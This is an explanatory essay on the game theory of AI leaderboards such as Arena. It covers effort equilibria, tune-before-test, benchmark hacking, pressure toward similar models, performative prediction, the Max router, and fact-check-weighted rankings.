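A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. In a *pure-strategy* equilibrium, each developer settles on one level of effort instead of choosing at random.

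A small example illustrates why there may be no such equilibrium. Suppose model A has quality 50 and model B has quality 48. Each unit of effort, up to ten units, adds one point to a model's score and lowers its developer's payoff by 1. First place is worth 10 and second place is worth nothing. Ties go to A. The table shows what happens if the two developers take turns responding to each other.

| | Effort on A | Effort on B | Score of A | Score of B | First place |
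|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither makes an effort | 0 | 0 | 50 | 48 | A |
| B's developer overtakes | 0 | 3 | 50 | 51 | B |
| A's developer catches up | 1 | 3 | 51 | 51 | A |
| B's developer overtakes again | 1 | 4 | 51 | 52 | B |
| After several more rounds | 7 | 9 | 57 | 57 | A |
| B's developer gives up | 7 | 0 | 57 | 48 | A |
| A's developer stops too | 0 | 0 | 50 | 48 | A |

When A has 57 points, B's developer would have to put in effort worth 10 to retake first place, which is the full value of first place. It therefore gives up. A's developer then no longer needs its effort and stops too, so both are back where they started. Whatever efforts the two choose, at least one of them would have preferred a different choice.

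Chen and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that effort has diminishing returns, that its cost rises at least in proportion, and that matching a stronger model is no easier for a weaker one at high scores than at low ones. Under these conditions, any pure equilibrium must rank the models by latent quality. The developer of the worst model will then be last regardless, so it makes no effort. The next-worst model stays ahead without effort, so its developer makes none either, and the same argument applies all the way up the ranking.

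The only possible pure equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody makes any effort. It exists only if, for every rank r below the first,

c(effort needed to overtake the model above) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

In the example, overtaking costs just over 2 and is worth 10, so the condition fails. If it fails for even one pair of neighbours, there is no pure equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues apply this result to current benchmarks in general, but it depends on whether overtaking another model takes little effort compared with the reward. That is most likely when models have nearly equal scores, as on an old test that every leading model passes or a new one that they all fail. It is also plausible for Arena's top ten models, which are within 26 points of each other.

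The pressure to overtake rivals is concentrated at the top if only first place is rewarded, and around tenth place if the top ten are rewarded equally. Rewards that fall gradually from rank to rank give each developer less reason to chase the one above. According to the theorem, large gaps in reward between neighbouring ranks cause the instability, although one passage in the paper attributes it to flat rewards.

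The theorem guarantees a correct ranking only in pure equilibria, where developers do not choose their efforts at random. In the example, if developers can spend any amount, there is an equilibrium in which they do choose at random. Each developer spends nothing 20% of the time. Otherwise, A's developer picks an amount between 0 and 8 and B's picks one between 2 and 10, with all amounts in each range equally likely. Together they spend 8 on average, most of what first place is worth, and the worse model comes first 48% of the time.

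### Training every model before the test

Chen and colleagues analyse a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same task data before scoring it. If this training adds an amount of preparation D, a model's score becomes v(θ, D + e). The developer's own effort e then adds less to the score, because the evaluator has already prepared the model.

Suppose the evaluator in the example gives both models eight units of training. A now scores 58 and B scores 56. B's developer can add only two more useful units, which would produce a tie, and ties go to A. B's developer therefore has no reason to train further, so A's developer has no reason to either.

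Chen and colleagues prove that more tuning never makes overtaking easier. Once there is enough tuning that the effort of overtaking at least offsets the benefit at every rank, the game has exactly one pure equilibrium, in which no developer makes any extra effort and the models rank by latent quality. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which this kind of tuning made rankings more consistent across benchmarks.

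To see how much tuning it might take, the researchers trained open-weight language models from the Qwen2.5 family on nine benchmarks, using each model's size as a proxy for its latent quality. Their main example is Winogrande, a common-sense test in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. They trained each model in steps of eight examples, fitted a curve to its accuracy, and used the curves to estimate how much further training would change the ranking.

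Without tuning by the evaluator, 18 extra steps were enough for one model to overtake another. After 500 steps of tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model needed another 5,890 steps to match the 14-billion-parameter model. After 3,000 steps, changing any model's rank would take at least 384,668 more steps, or about three million examples.

The figure comes from extending the fitted curves, since nobody trained a model for that long. Where a curve is almost flat, a small error in its height changes the estimate enormously. The finding that overtaking becomes much harder is more reliable than the figure.

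The models also differed greatly in size, which makes overtaking harder than it would be between models of similar quality. On HellaSwag, another test of common sense, a smaller model could not match a larger one even with further training. Chen and colleagues expect competing developers' models to be much closer in quality than these were.

Their formula shows why closeness matters. The tuning needed to stop one developer from overtaking another is roughly

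(reward ÷ effort needed to overtake without tuning)^γ

with the reward expressed in training steps. The exponent γ compares how quickly the two models learn, and is near 1 if the weaker one learns almost as fast as the stronger. For the hardest pair to stabilise on Winogrande, overtaking took about 13.7 steps and γ was 0.33. The right-hand column shows what would happen with a γ of 0.9. Since the formula leaves out a constant factor, the figures are only rough.

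| Value of moving up one rank, in training steps | Tuning needed, γ = 0.33 | Tuning needed, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 steps | 48 steps |
| 100,000 | 19 steps | 3,000 steps |

If one model learns much faster than the other, the evaluator can protect the ranking with a little tuning, even when the reward is large. If they learn at nearly the same rate, the evaluator must do far more tuning, and the amount needed grows almost as fast as the reward.

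### Would it work on Arena?

The evaluator must be able to train the models it ranks. Anyone can train an open-weight model, but Google and Anthropic would have to give Arena access to the parameters of their proprietary models or train them on Arena's behalf. A company that trained its own model could secretly train it more than agreed. Arena would also have to pay to train hundreds of models and collect new votes on each one.

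It is less clear what the resulting ranking would mean to a customer. If Arena trained every model on the same winning answers, they would all move towards the style that voters like, and the ranking would depend more on what the models can do and less on how well each developer had prepared. But customers would still use the released model, which could be wordy or blunt in ways the retrained one is not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts.

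Their game also treats quality as a single number, which can combine several abilities, such as coding and writing, but only with fixed weights. On Arena, the weights depend on the voters, who may value warmth or agreement more than they should. Tuning every model on their votes would make the ranking fairer to developers by removing one developer's advantage in preparation, but it would still reward whatever voters prefer and so would not measure accuracy any better.

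Finally, the case study used questions with known answers, and the theory assumes exact scores. Arena's scores contain random error, which changes the game.

### When some of the effort is useful

In *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) study contests like those on Kaggle. They include random error and also let contestants make lasting improvements to their models. They divide effort into two kinds. Creative effort develops new methods or adapts old ones to the problem. "Mechanistic" effort is trial and error with standard tools, which raises the contest score without producing anything useful elsewhere.

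The paper classifies the methods of one Kaggle winner, who had to predict heart disease from patients' records. Repurposing a type of neural network normally used to compress images counts as creative, while running a ready-made program that searches for useful combinations of variables counts as mechanical.

A contestant's average score is

μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b)

where a is creative effort, b is mechanical effort and θ is ability. Ability makes creative effort more productive but does not affect mechanical effort. The actual score varies randomly around μ. Contestants receive a prize for their rank and a private benefit from a good score, such as a better reputation, and pay for their total effort.

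Qiu and colleagues prove that this game does have a pure equilibrium. Contestants do not know each other's ability, and because scores are partly random, a little more effort only slightly raises the chance of a better rank. The two developers in the earlier example never settled because each could secure a higher place by doing just enough to get ahead, which is not possible here.

The paper defines a contestant as *benchmark hacking* if they put in more mechanical effort, but no more creative effort, than they would on the same work without prizes. Suppose the first four units of mechanical effort add 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to any contestant's score. Creative effort adds the same amounts for an able contestant but only half a point per unit for a weak one. A point is worth 1 without prizes and 1.5 with them, and contestants make every unit of effort worth more than 2.5.

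| Contestant | Units of effort without prizes | Units of effort with prizes | Hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 2 creative, 2 mechanical | 3 creative, 3 mechanical | No |
| Weak | 0 creative, 2 mechanical | 0 creative, 3 mechanical | Yes |

This matches the paper's general result that contestants below some level of ability hack and those above it do not. But the paper's definition of hacking is lenient toward able contestants, because their mechanical effort rises just as much. A leading AI company could spend heavily on winning votes and not count as hacking, provided it also did a little more real research.

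Qiu and colleagues also find that larger gaps between prizes lead to better scores and fewer contestants hacking. This seems to conflict with the finding that large gaps between ranks make competition unstable, but that finding comes from Chen and colleagues' game, where all effort is wasted and an evaluator therefore wants less of it. When effort can also be creative, bigger prizes can make it worthwhile for more contestants to develop something new. Which result applies better to Arena depends on how much of what developers do to win votes also helps users.

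Qiu and colleagues report that data from 26 Kaggle contests support their predictions, but they could not observe effort directly. They took steadily rising scores as a sign of creative work and erratic scores as a sign of trial and error. Patient, routine tuning could also produce steady gains, so the evidence is weaker than a direct record of what contestants did.

### Does competition make models alike?

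Users can choose one model for coding and another for writing, so they benefit if models have different strengths. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) find that strong developers who want to win as many comparisons as possible may make their models too similar.

In their theory, each model has a value to users on each task. Users pick a model for each task with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so they usually, but not always, pick the better one. A newcomer divides a fixed total value among the tasks to get the highest average win rate.

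In one of the paper's examples, an existing model is worth 5 on each of two tasks, say coding and writing, and a newcomer has a total of 12 to divide between them.

| | Newcomer worth 6 on both | Newcomer worth 12 on coding, 0 on writing |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on coding | 73% | 99.9% |
| Win rate on writing | 73% | 0.7% |
| Average win rate | 73% | 50% |
| Average weighted win rate | 4.4 | 6.0 |
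| Average value that users receive | 5.7 | 8.5 |

A new model gets a higher win rate if its improvements are split evenly between coding and writing than if it specialises in coding. Once it is well ahead on coding, further improvement there wins it few additional comparisons. But users would be better off with the specialist, because they could use it for coding and the existing model for writing.

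Competition pushes developers to match a rival's mix of strengths and weaknesses, which does not always mean building a model that is equally good at everything. If the existing model were worth 7 on coding and 3 on writing, the newcomer would do best with 8 and 4.

A weak newcomer, however, does better by specialising. With a total of only 8 to divide, an even split loses most comparisons on both tasks and wins 27% on average, whereas putting everything into one task wins 48%. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a newcomer with a large enough total always equalises its win rates across tasks. In the first example, the proof covers totals of 20 or more, though an even split is already the best choice at 12.

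Two established developers making small improvements also converge on the same task, the one on which they are most evenly matched. If a model wins a share p of the comparisons on a task, a small increase in its value there raises its win rate in proportion to p(1 − p). Its rival wins 1 − p, so p(1 − p) is the same for both, and it is largest when p is closest to 1/2.

### Weighting wins by value

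Donahue and Raghavan propose a *weighted win rate*, which multiplies a model's chance of being chosen by the value of its answer. In the example, the specialist averages 6.0 and the even split 4.4, so the developer would now specialise. They prove that users are strictly better off under this measure whenever a newcomer is strong enough for the proof about plain win rate to apply.

A leaderboard could measure value by asking voters to choose the winning answer and rate it from one to ten. But people find ratings harder to give consistently than choices. On Arena, a warm tone or a flattering remark could also raise both an answer's chance of winning and its rating, so developers might gain even more from warmth and flattery than they do now.

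The weighted measure also gives developers no reason to decline a task they are bad at, because a worthless answer and no answer both score zero. For users, a worthless answer is worse, since they may choose it by mistake. Improving a weak model can also harm users, because they then choose it over a better one much more often. If one model is worth 5 on a task and another improves from 1 to 4, the average value users receive falls from 4.9 to 4.7. Donahue and Raghavan show that weighted win rate can do worse than plain win rate when one of two developers is in this position on both tasks.

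They tested the measure on MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of 13 tasks, each scored from 0 to 10. They calculated how a new model should distribute 120 points across the tasks to compete with the three weakest models in the data. To maximise plain win rate, it should score between 6 and 10 on every task. To maximise weighted win rate, it should score 10 on 12 tasks and 0 on the last. That model is hardly a specialist in the usual sense, because the cap on scores leaves little room to specialise. No developer responded to the measure, so the test shows only which strategy is best in theory.

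Plain win rate makes a ranking harder to game, an advantage that weighting could weaken. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On a collection of 24 tasks, a typical model needed 22 if the ranking used average win rate, but only 13 if it used average scores. With average scores, a very high score on one task can make up for weakness on others. When only wins count, a developer gains little from an overwhelming lead on a few tasks, which also discourages specialist models.

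### When different strengths survive

Raman and colleagues also study developers who want a high win rate, but find that these developers can remain different from one another. In their theory, each developer decides how much to invest in each ability and bears the cost. Some gain more from investing in coding and others from investing in writing, perhaps because of their staff, data or earlier work.

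In one of their examples, two developers compete on two equally important tasks. Each developer is four times as productive on its own best task as on the other, and returns diminish as investment grows. In equilibrium, each invests only in its best task and wins two thirds of the comparisons there. Starting to invest in the other task would return only half of what it cost.

Under the same scoring rule, if both developers were equally productive on both tasks, there would be an equilibrium in which they each split their investment evenly between the tasks and built identical models. Raman and colleagues prove more generally that developers with similar abilities to turn investment into performance can end up with similar models, and that lasting differences in costs can keep their models different.

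Donahue and Raghavan's newcomer, by contrast, can move value from coding to writing without loss. Suppose instead that, in the first example, each of the newcomer's 12 units is worth 1 on coding but only 0.4 on writing. The even split then wins only 40% of comparisons on average, and the newcomer does best by specialising, with about ten units in coding. Plain win rate encourages developers to build similar models mainly when they find all tasks about equally easy to improve.

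Developers with different abilities can still produce similar models. In another of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers invest in completely different things but produce models with almost the same profile, because one task has nearly two thirds of the weight and both find a way to improve on it.

These developers maximise win rate, which rises gradually as a model improves, whereas the developers in Chen and colleagues' model care about rank, which changes suddenly. Raman and colleagues show that their game could also lose its pure equilibrium if votes separated models so sharply that a slight lead won nearly every comparison. On Arena, a small lead wins barely more than half of the battles, but with enough votes it still determines rank. Competition may therefore be more stable among developers who want satisfied users than among those who want to announce first place.

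### What has happened on Arena

Raman and colleagues looked for these patterns in Arena's scores from March 2024 to September 2026. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations. They used eight categories that Arena published throughout that period, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each developer's best model, they removed the effects of its overall strength and of the category's average score to see where the model did better or worse than expected.

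The researchers found no common profile. On average, developers' strengths were about as similar as random shuffling of the developers within each category would produce. Some developers did resemble each other. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively good at following instructions and handling long requests.

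Some strengths and weaknesses also lasted. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed above expectation or stayed below it in all ten quarters. If each quarter were an independent coin toss, fewer than one combination would be expected to do this. This comparison exaggerates how unusual the result is, because developers often keep the same best model from one quarter to the next. Developers' particular strengths first grew and then shrank, so models may have become somewhat more alike recently.

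New models tended to improve most where their developer had been furthest behind, and this held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. Raman and colleagues split about 116,000 battles in half and compared the scores from each half to see how much of the effect random error could explain. Random error alone produced about a fifth of it. Another check suggested that developers were catching up on their own weaknesses more than responding to unusually strong rivals.

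Win rate gives developers little reason to favour the categories where they trail. By the formula p(1 − p), where p is the win rate, a small gain in Arena points raises win rate about 2% less for a model that is 50 points behind its rival than for one that is level. A more likely explanation for developers catching up is that their weak categories still have easy gains left. If so, they would catch up even if they ignored the ranking, and the researchers do not claim that Arena causes the pattern.

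The top of the ranking has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and over the 50th by 66%. Part of this may be due to the growing number of models, which puts more of them close to the leader even if developers are no more evenly matched. But the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also grew to 2.4 times its earlier level. As the gaps shrink, developers need smaller score gains to overtake one another, and the competition moves closer to the unstable case that Chen and colleagues describe.

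Customers have also spread out across developers. Raman and colleagues examined traffic starting in January 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. By August 2026, the number of equally popular developers that would produce the same concentration of use had grown to 2.7 times its starting level. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text. That range is wide, since a model 150 points behind wins only about 30% of its battles with the leader. Many customers evidently choose a model for reasons such as price or skill at a particular task, rather than a few places in the ranking.

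These are encouraging signs for variety, but the eight categories describe what users ask for, not how models answer. Models could have become more alike in how long and warm their answers are, or in how readily they agree with users, while keeping different strengths in coding and creative writing.

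## How a published ranking changes what it measures

Arena calculates its scores from votes on the models that developers enter, and developers build their next models with those scores in mind. Each ranking therefore depends partly on votes on models that the previous ranking helped shape. Oskar Morgenstern described the same problem in economics in 1928, when he argued that an influential economic forecast changes the economy it is about, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*.

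*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The paper defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when an app reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it.

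Strategic classification predicts how people respond to a rule from what they stand to gain or lose. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that performative prediction instead assumes only that the data change smoothly with the rule. That assumption suits a leaderboard, where the data also depend on voters and visitors who are not trying to score well.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

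Let θ be the published rule and D(θ) the data that result once everyone has responded to it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the rule's error on one data point z, the *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

A rule is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about itself:

θ_stable = argmin over θ of [average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_stable)]

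Anyone who refits a stable rule on new data gets the same rule back. On a leaderboard, the terms correspond roughly to these things:

| Term | On Arena |
|---|---|
| Rule | The published scores and the adjustments behind them, such as style control |
| Data | The battles that follow, which depend on the models, the prompts and the voters' tastes |
| Error | How badly the scores predict the votes |
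| Stable rule | A ranking that Arena would publish again after everyone had responded to it |
| Optimal rule | The ranking that best predicts the votes it brings about |

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two kinds of rule can differ. Suppose a coin would land heads 60% of the time if nobody forecast it, and each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50% makes heads 0.2 points more likely. A forecast of 62.5% is stable, because heads then comes up 62.5% of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 66.7%, which makes heads come up only 63.3% of the time. This exaggerated forecast has less error because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

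Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between predicting well by *learning* existing patterns and by *steering* people towards more predictable behaviour. A leaderboard could likewise predict votes better by making voters more alike, without providing any more information about the models. Even the rule that best predicts votes can favour an answer that flatters the user or contains an error nobody noticed.

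### When refitting settles down

Arena refits its scores as new votes arrive. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, the most that the data can change for each unit of change in the rule. The change in the data is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The *strong convexity* γ describes how sharply the error must rise as the rule moves away from its best value. The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the rule or the data change. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If ε is at least γ/β, refitting may never converge.

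When the error is a squared difference, γ and β are equal, so the limit for ε is 1. Suppose Arena estimates how many points voters add for each unit of extra length, and deducts that many points per unit from the scores. With no deduction, the estimate is 20 points. When the deduction is larger, developers cut padding. The answers that stay long then mostly have a good reason to be long, so voters reward length more. The next estimate is 20 + ε × the current deduction.

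| Refit | Deduction if ε = 0.5 | Deduction if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 44 |
| 3 | 35 | 73 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 107 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 149 |

The deduction levels off at 40 points with the weaker response, but with the stronger one it keeps growing until something outside the formula, such as a cap, stops it.

Refitting can also cycle indefinitely. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the rule is at least one half and 1 if it is less, so refitting gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. This could happen if all developers stopped padding as soon as the deduction passed some threshold. Arena would then find no padding and drop the deduction, and the padding would return. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that such sudden jumps follow from the usual assumption that everyone responds perfectly rationally, and that real responses are often more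 gradual.

The number of learners also matters, because developers retrain on votes while Arena refits its scores. Suppose four developers each match their answers to the length voters last preferred, and for every ten words one of them adds, voters come to prefer answers three words longer. If only one developer responds, adding ten words leads it to add three more, then about one, and the increases shrink toward zero. If all four respond and start by adding ten words each, they each add 12 more, then about 14, and answers keep growing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe results showing that several learners can reach a stable point together under suitable conditions. But a developer that considers only its own influence could miss the combined effect.

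They also compare publishing a new rule after every data point with collecting more data before each new rule. Publishing after every data point works well when the data respond only weakly to the published rule. Waiting requires more data in total but fewer published rules, and it converges faster when the response is stronger. By analogy, a leaderboard that developers optimize for heavily might do better to change its adjustments once or twice a year than every few weeks.

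### How far the theorem reaches

These results are proofs about a mathematical model, and Arena does not meet all of its conditions. In a plain Bradley-Terry fit, adding the same number to every score leaves the error unchanged, so the error is not strongly convex. Arena can rule this out by fixing one model's score, but the error from a single battle still does not depend on the scores of models that did not take part. Adding a small penalty for extreme scores would make the error strongly convex, but it would also pull the scores slightly closer together.

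The theorem also assumes that publishing the same rule twice produces the same data both times. That is unrealistic for a leaderboard, because developers keep what they have learned and models improve regardless of the ranking. Nobody knows ε for Arena. Perdomo and colleagues tested refitting on a credit-scoring task that used real applicants' records, but they calculated the applicants' responses from a formula rather than observing them.

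The theory therefore cannot predict whether Arena's ranking will settle. The logic of its definitions still applies, including the point that a stable ranking can still reward the wrong thing.

### When everyone has adopted the same style

Suppose an Arena ranking has no style control, and model A leads model B by 20 points because its answers are better. Suppose also that padding gains a model 26 points with voters but wastes readers' time.

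| Who pads | A's lead over B in the ranking | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | No time wasted |
| Only B | −6 | B's readers lose time |
| Both | 20 | All readers lose time |

When both developers pad, the ranking is the same as when neither does, because padding helps both models equally. The ranking is also stable, since new votes produce the same ranking and a developer that stopped padding would lose 26 points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never contradict the rule.

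Style control would help while some models pad their answers and others don't, but it estimates the effect of length on votes from battles in which the two answers differ in length. If all models padded, those differences would shrink and the effect would be harder to estimate. It would be impossible to estimate only if all answers were equally long, and real answers vary in length from prompt to prompt.

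Arena could create the missing variation by showing some users a shortened version of an answer, then check whether they finished their task sooner. Votes alone would not be enough, since voters in this example prefer the padded version.

### Are voters and prompts changing?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for changes in Arena's voters using 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had enough early and late votes to compare directly, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

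The rise remained when the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and when they compared only votes cast between changes to the voting page. It also appeared among votes from the same network address, at 1.90 points a month, so a changing crowd of voters does not explain all of it. Newcomers' first recorded vote on a given pair was also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they arrived.

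By contrast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024. Higher standards should therefore have little effect on the order of models, but they can change the gaps between their ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, as in the ratings Chen and colleagues calculated. If the share of votes that pick a winner falls from 64% to 54%, and the stronger model still wins two thirds of them, the gap shrinks from about 75 points to 63.

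The study does not show that the ranking raised people's standards. Models on Arena improved almost linearly over the period, so anything else that grew over the same months would fit the votes equally well. Newcomers' harsher first votes suggest that much of the change came from people's use of AI elsewhere. Preferences can also shift without any leaderboard. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on people's earlier answers to predict their later ones, and in three of four settings the predictions got worse over time for some participants.

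There is less evidence of change in how voters respond to style. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. But three months is short compared with the time it takes to build a model, and the coefficients could also be stable because the ranking had already settled.

Users submitted more coding prompts and more hard requests, but Arena itself caused some of the recorded changes. It redesigned the site in May 2025 and replaced the AI model that sorts prompts into categories. The new model applies the "instruction following" label more strictly, which largely explains why that category shrank.

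Google's nano-banana is a clearer case of feedback. In August 2025, this image model attracted so many people who wanted pictures that their requests turned up in the ranking for models that read images, even where the models could not produce any. In September, Arena added a filter that removes those requests. But those visitors probably came more for the model itself than for its rank.

### Max, a router trained on votes

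Arena also uses votes to decide which models people talk to. Max, released in February 2026, is a *router*, a system that passes each prompt to one of several models. Arena's *Introducing Max* says the router is based on more than five million votes. A test version code-named "theta-hat" entered battles like any other model and came first overall with a score of 1,500. Max had learned from the votes of the same community that judged it, so this result is weak evidence that other people would like its choices as much. Arena also reports that Max roughly matched the best models on fixed tests it had not been optimised for.

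A faster version of Max scored 1,495 and began answering more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena made this version the default for Direct Chat, where a user talks to one model at a time. In May 2026, Arena extended Max to search, images and web development. On the ranking for models that read images, Max sent 62% of battle prompts to a single version of GPT-5.2, according to Arena's *Multimodal Max*. Sending the other 38% to other models raised Max's score by 12 points.

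A router can turn a small lead into a large difference in use. Someone choosing between two models 3 points apart in the ranking might reasonably pick either, but a router that always picks the model voters are more likely to prefer would send every such prompt to the same one. Max also considers speed, but a small lead can still have this effect, which gives developers another reason to chase small gains.

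Routing could also encourage variety among models. A model that is excellent at legal questions and mediocre at everything else would rank low overall, but a good router would still send it the legal questions. This counters the tendency towards evenly balanced models that Donahue and Raghavan found when developers maximise their average win rate.

Max may also affect the votes that Arena collects. Arena turns some direct chats into battles, and voters tend to favour the organisation whose model they have just used. If those chats include conversations with Max, the companies whose models Max chooses gain an advantage in the votes. Arena corrects for this bias in its rankings and would need to do the same when it retrains Max. Otherwise, Max could learn to keep choosing companies partly because it had chosen them before.

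### How much power does one leaderboard have?

*Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of how far a company can steer the people who use its platform. For each action the company could take, such as a change to its ranking formula, the measure compares each participant's data with what they would have been without the action:

P = the largest value, over all possible actions, of the average change per participant

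Suppose Arena doubled its deduction for length, and three developers responded by shortening their average answers by 100, 20 and 0 words. The average change is 40 words, so Arena's power over answer length is at least that large. It could be larger, since a different action by Arena might have a greater effect.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a company with no performative power can only learn to predict people as they are, and that the more power it has, the more it may gain by steering people, or changing them. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and it has less when its users have alternatives. Two companies offering perfect substitutes have none, because people would leave either one rather than adapt to it.

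Competition might limit Arena's power over developers less than expected. Scale AI and Artificial Analysis run rival rankings, but a developer can enter them all alongside Arena and advertise whichever result is best. If the press and customers follow Arena most closely, developers will still adapt to its rules.

Arena's influence on readers would be easier to measure. It could show some visitors a table in which two models with overlapping confidence intervals have swapped places, then count how often each visitor tries them. Both orders would be consistent with the votes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof in *Performative Power* that, if users do not affect one another, the effect of swapping two items gives a lower limit on a platform's power. Developers do affect one another, so the same experiment would not work on them.

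### Measuring the feedback

No published study appears to have estimated the sensitivity of a real leaderboard, but some of the data needed to do so now exist. In April 2026, Arena released the full history of its published rankings since May 2023. Four of its rankings, including text and search, come in versions with and without style control. The difference between a model's two scores measures how much it gains from style. If developers respond to style control, models released after Arena made style control the default for text should gain less from style than earlier models did.

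A researcher cannot detect a change that all developers make together from scores alone, and would also need the lengths of the answers, which Arena's released battles include for some periods. Models that never change could help separate changes in the models from changes in the voters. Chen and colleagues used other unchanged pairs to estimate how much harsher voters had become. When they subtracted this estimate from each model's results, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

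In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search ranking for style but apparently kept the adjustment for text, which offers another test of whether developers respond to ranking rules. If they do, answers from models with web search should since have become longer or more heavily formatted relative to text answers. But developers often use the same underlying model for both, which would hide part of the effect.

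An experiment would give a clearer answer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that researchers can identify the effect of predictions on outcomes if the predictions were suitably randomised, but that this is not guaranteed if the predictions follow a smooth rule with no randomness. Arena could announce a larger deduction for length in a few randomly chosen categories and keep it there for a year. If increasing the deduction by 10 points made the measured value of length rise by 3 points more in those categories than in the others, the response would be 0.3. In the squared-error example above, refitting would then settle, because 0.3 is well below the limit of 1.

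## Rankings that add accuracy, conduct and minority tastes

A ranking based on votes can stabilize and still reward confident errors, because voters who miss an error once will usually miss it again. Correcting the scores for style or for extra copies doesn't fix this, since votes don't record which claims were true. In 2026, Arena began publishing rankings that use other evidence, including fact-checks of answers and logs of what AI agents did while working for users. Researchers have also proposed a ranking that gives weight to large groups of voters with unusual tastes. These designs change which kinds of work help a developer's model rank higher, and most of them create new shortcuts to a high rank.

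### Combining votes with fact-checks

In July 2026, Arena used the fact-checks from its audit to rank text and search models by accuracy and votes together. For each answer in a battle, it averages the probabilities that the AI search agents gave of each checkable claim being true. The answer with the higher average wins on accuracy, and a wider gap counts as a clearer win.

For answers A and B with averages p_A and p_B, A's share of the win is

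y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p_A − p_B) / T))

The constant T determines how quickly the share changes with the gap. Arena chose it so that the accuracy results vary as much as human votes do. It then finds the scores R that best explain the votes and the accuracy results together, by minimising

L(R) = (1 − w) × L_votes(R) + w × L_facts(R)

plus a small penalty for extreme scores. Each L is the usual Bradley-Terry error, and w is 0.25. Arena presumably averages each part over its own battles. If it simply added them up, millions of votes would swamp the much smaller number of audited battles, and a weight of 25% would have almost no effect.

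Suppose a user asks about the history of a bridge. Answer A makes five checkable claims, one of them doubtful, and answer B makes two. The user votes for A because it is fuller. With T set to 0.1 for illustration, the battle comes out like this:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each claim is true | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Vote | 1 | 0 |
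| Accuracy result | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Combined result (75% vote, 25% accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A still wins this battle, but by a smaller margin. If A won 60% of the votes against B and every accuracy result were like this one, A's combined win rate would be 50.4%, and its lead would shrink from 70 Arena points to about 2.

### Making fewer claims

Arena had to decide how to treat answers that make no checkable claims, such as a poem or a refusal. It never penalises them.

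| Who makes checkable claims | Accuracy result |
|---|---|
| Both models | The model with the higher average wins, by a margin that depends on the gap |
| One model, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One model, and its claims are false on the whole | That model loses |
| Neither model | The battle counts only for its vote |

This rule gives some developers a reason to avoid facts. The next table shows what A's developer could do about battles like the one above. The right-hand column shows how far A's share of the votes could fall before the change stopped being worthwhile.

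| Change to answer A | A's accuracy result | Votes it could afford to lose (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.21 | – |
| Add five obvious truths, each 99% certain | 0.37 | 5 |
| Leave out the doubtful claim | 0.45 | 8 |
| Correct the doubtful claim | 0.47 | 8 |
| Make no checkable claims | 0.50 | 10 |

A gets a better accuracy result by making no factual claims than by correcting its mistake, because B would still be slightly more accurate after the correction. Votes are meant to prevent this. Someone who asked about a bridge and got no facts would probably choose the other answer, and A would lose its gain if its share of the votes fell by more than 10 percentage points. Votes protect less well against this when the user doesn't much want facts. A model that is asked for encouragement before an exam can leave out its claims about sleep and memory and lose almost no votes.

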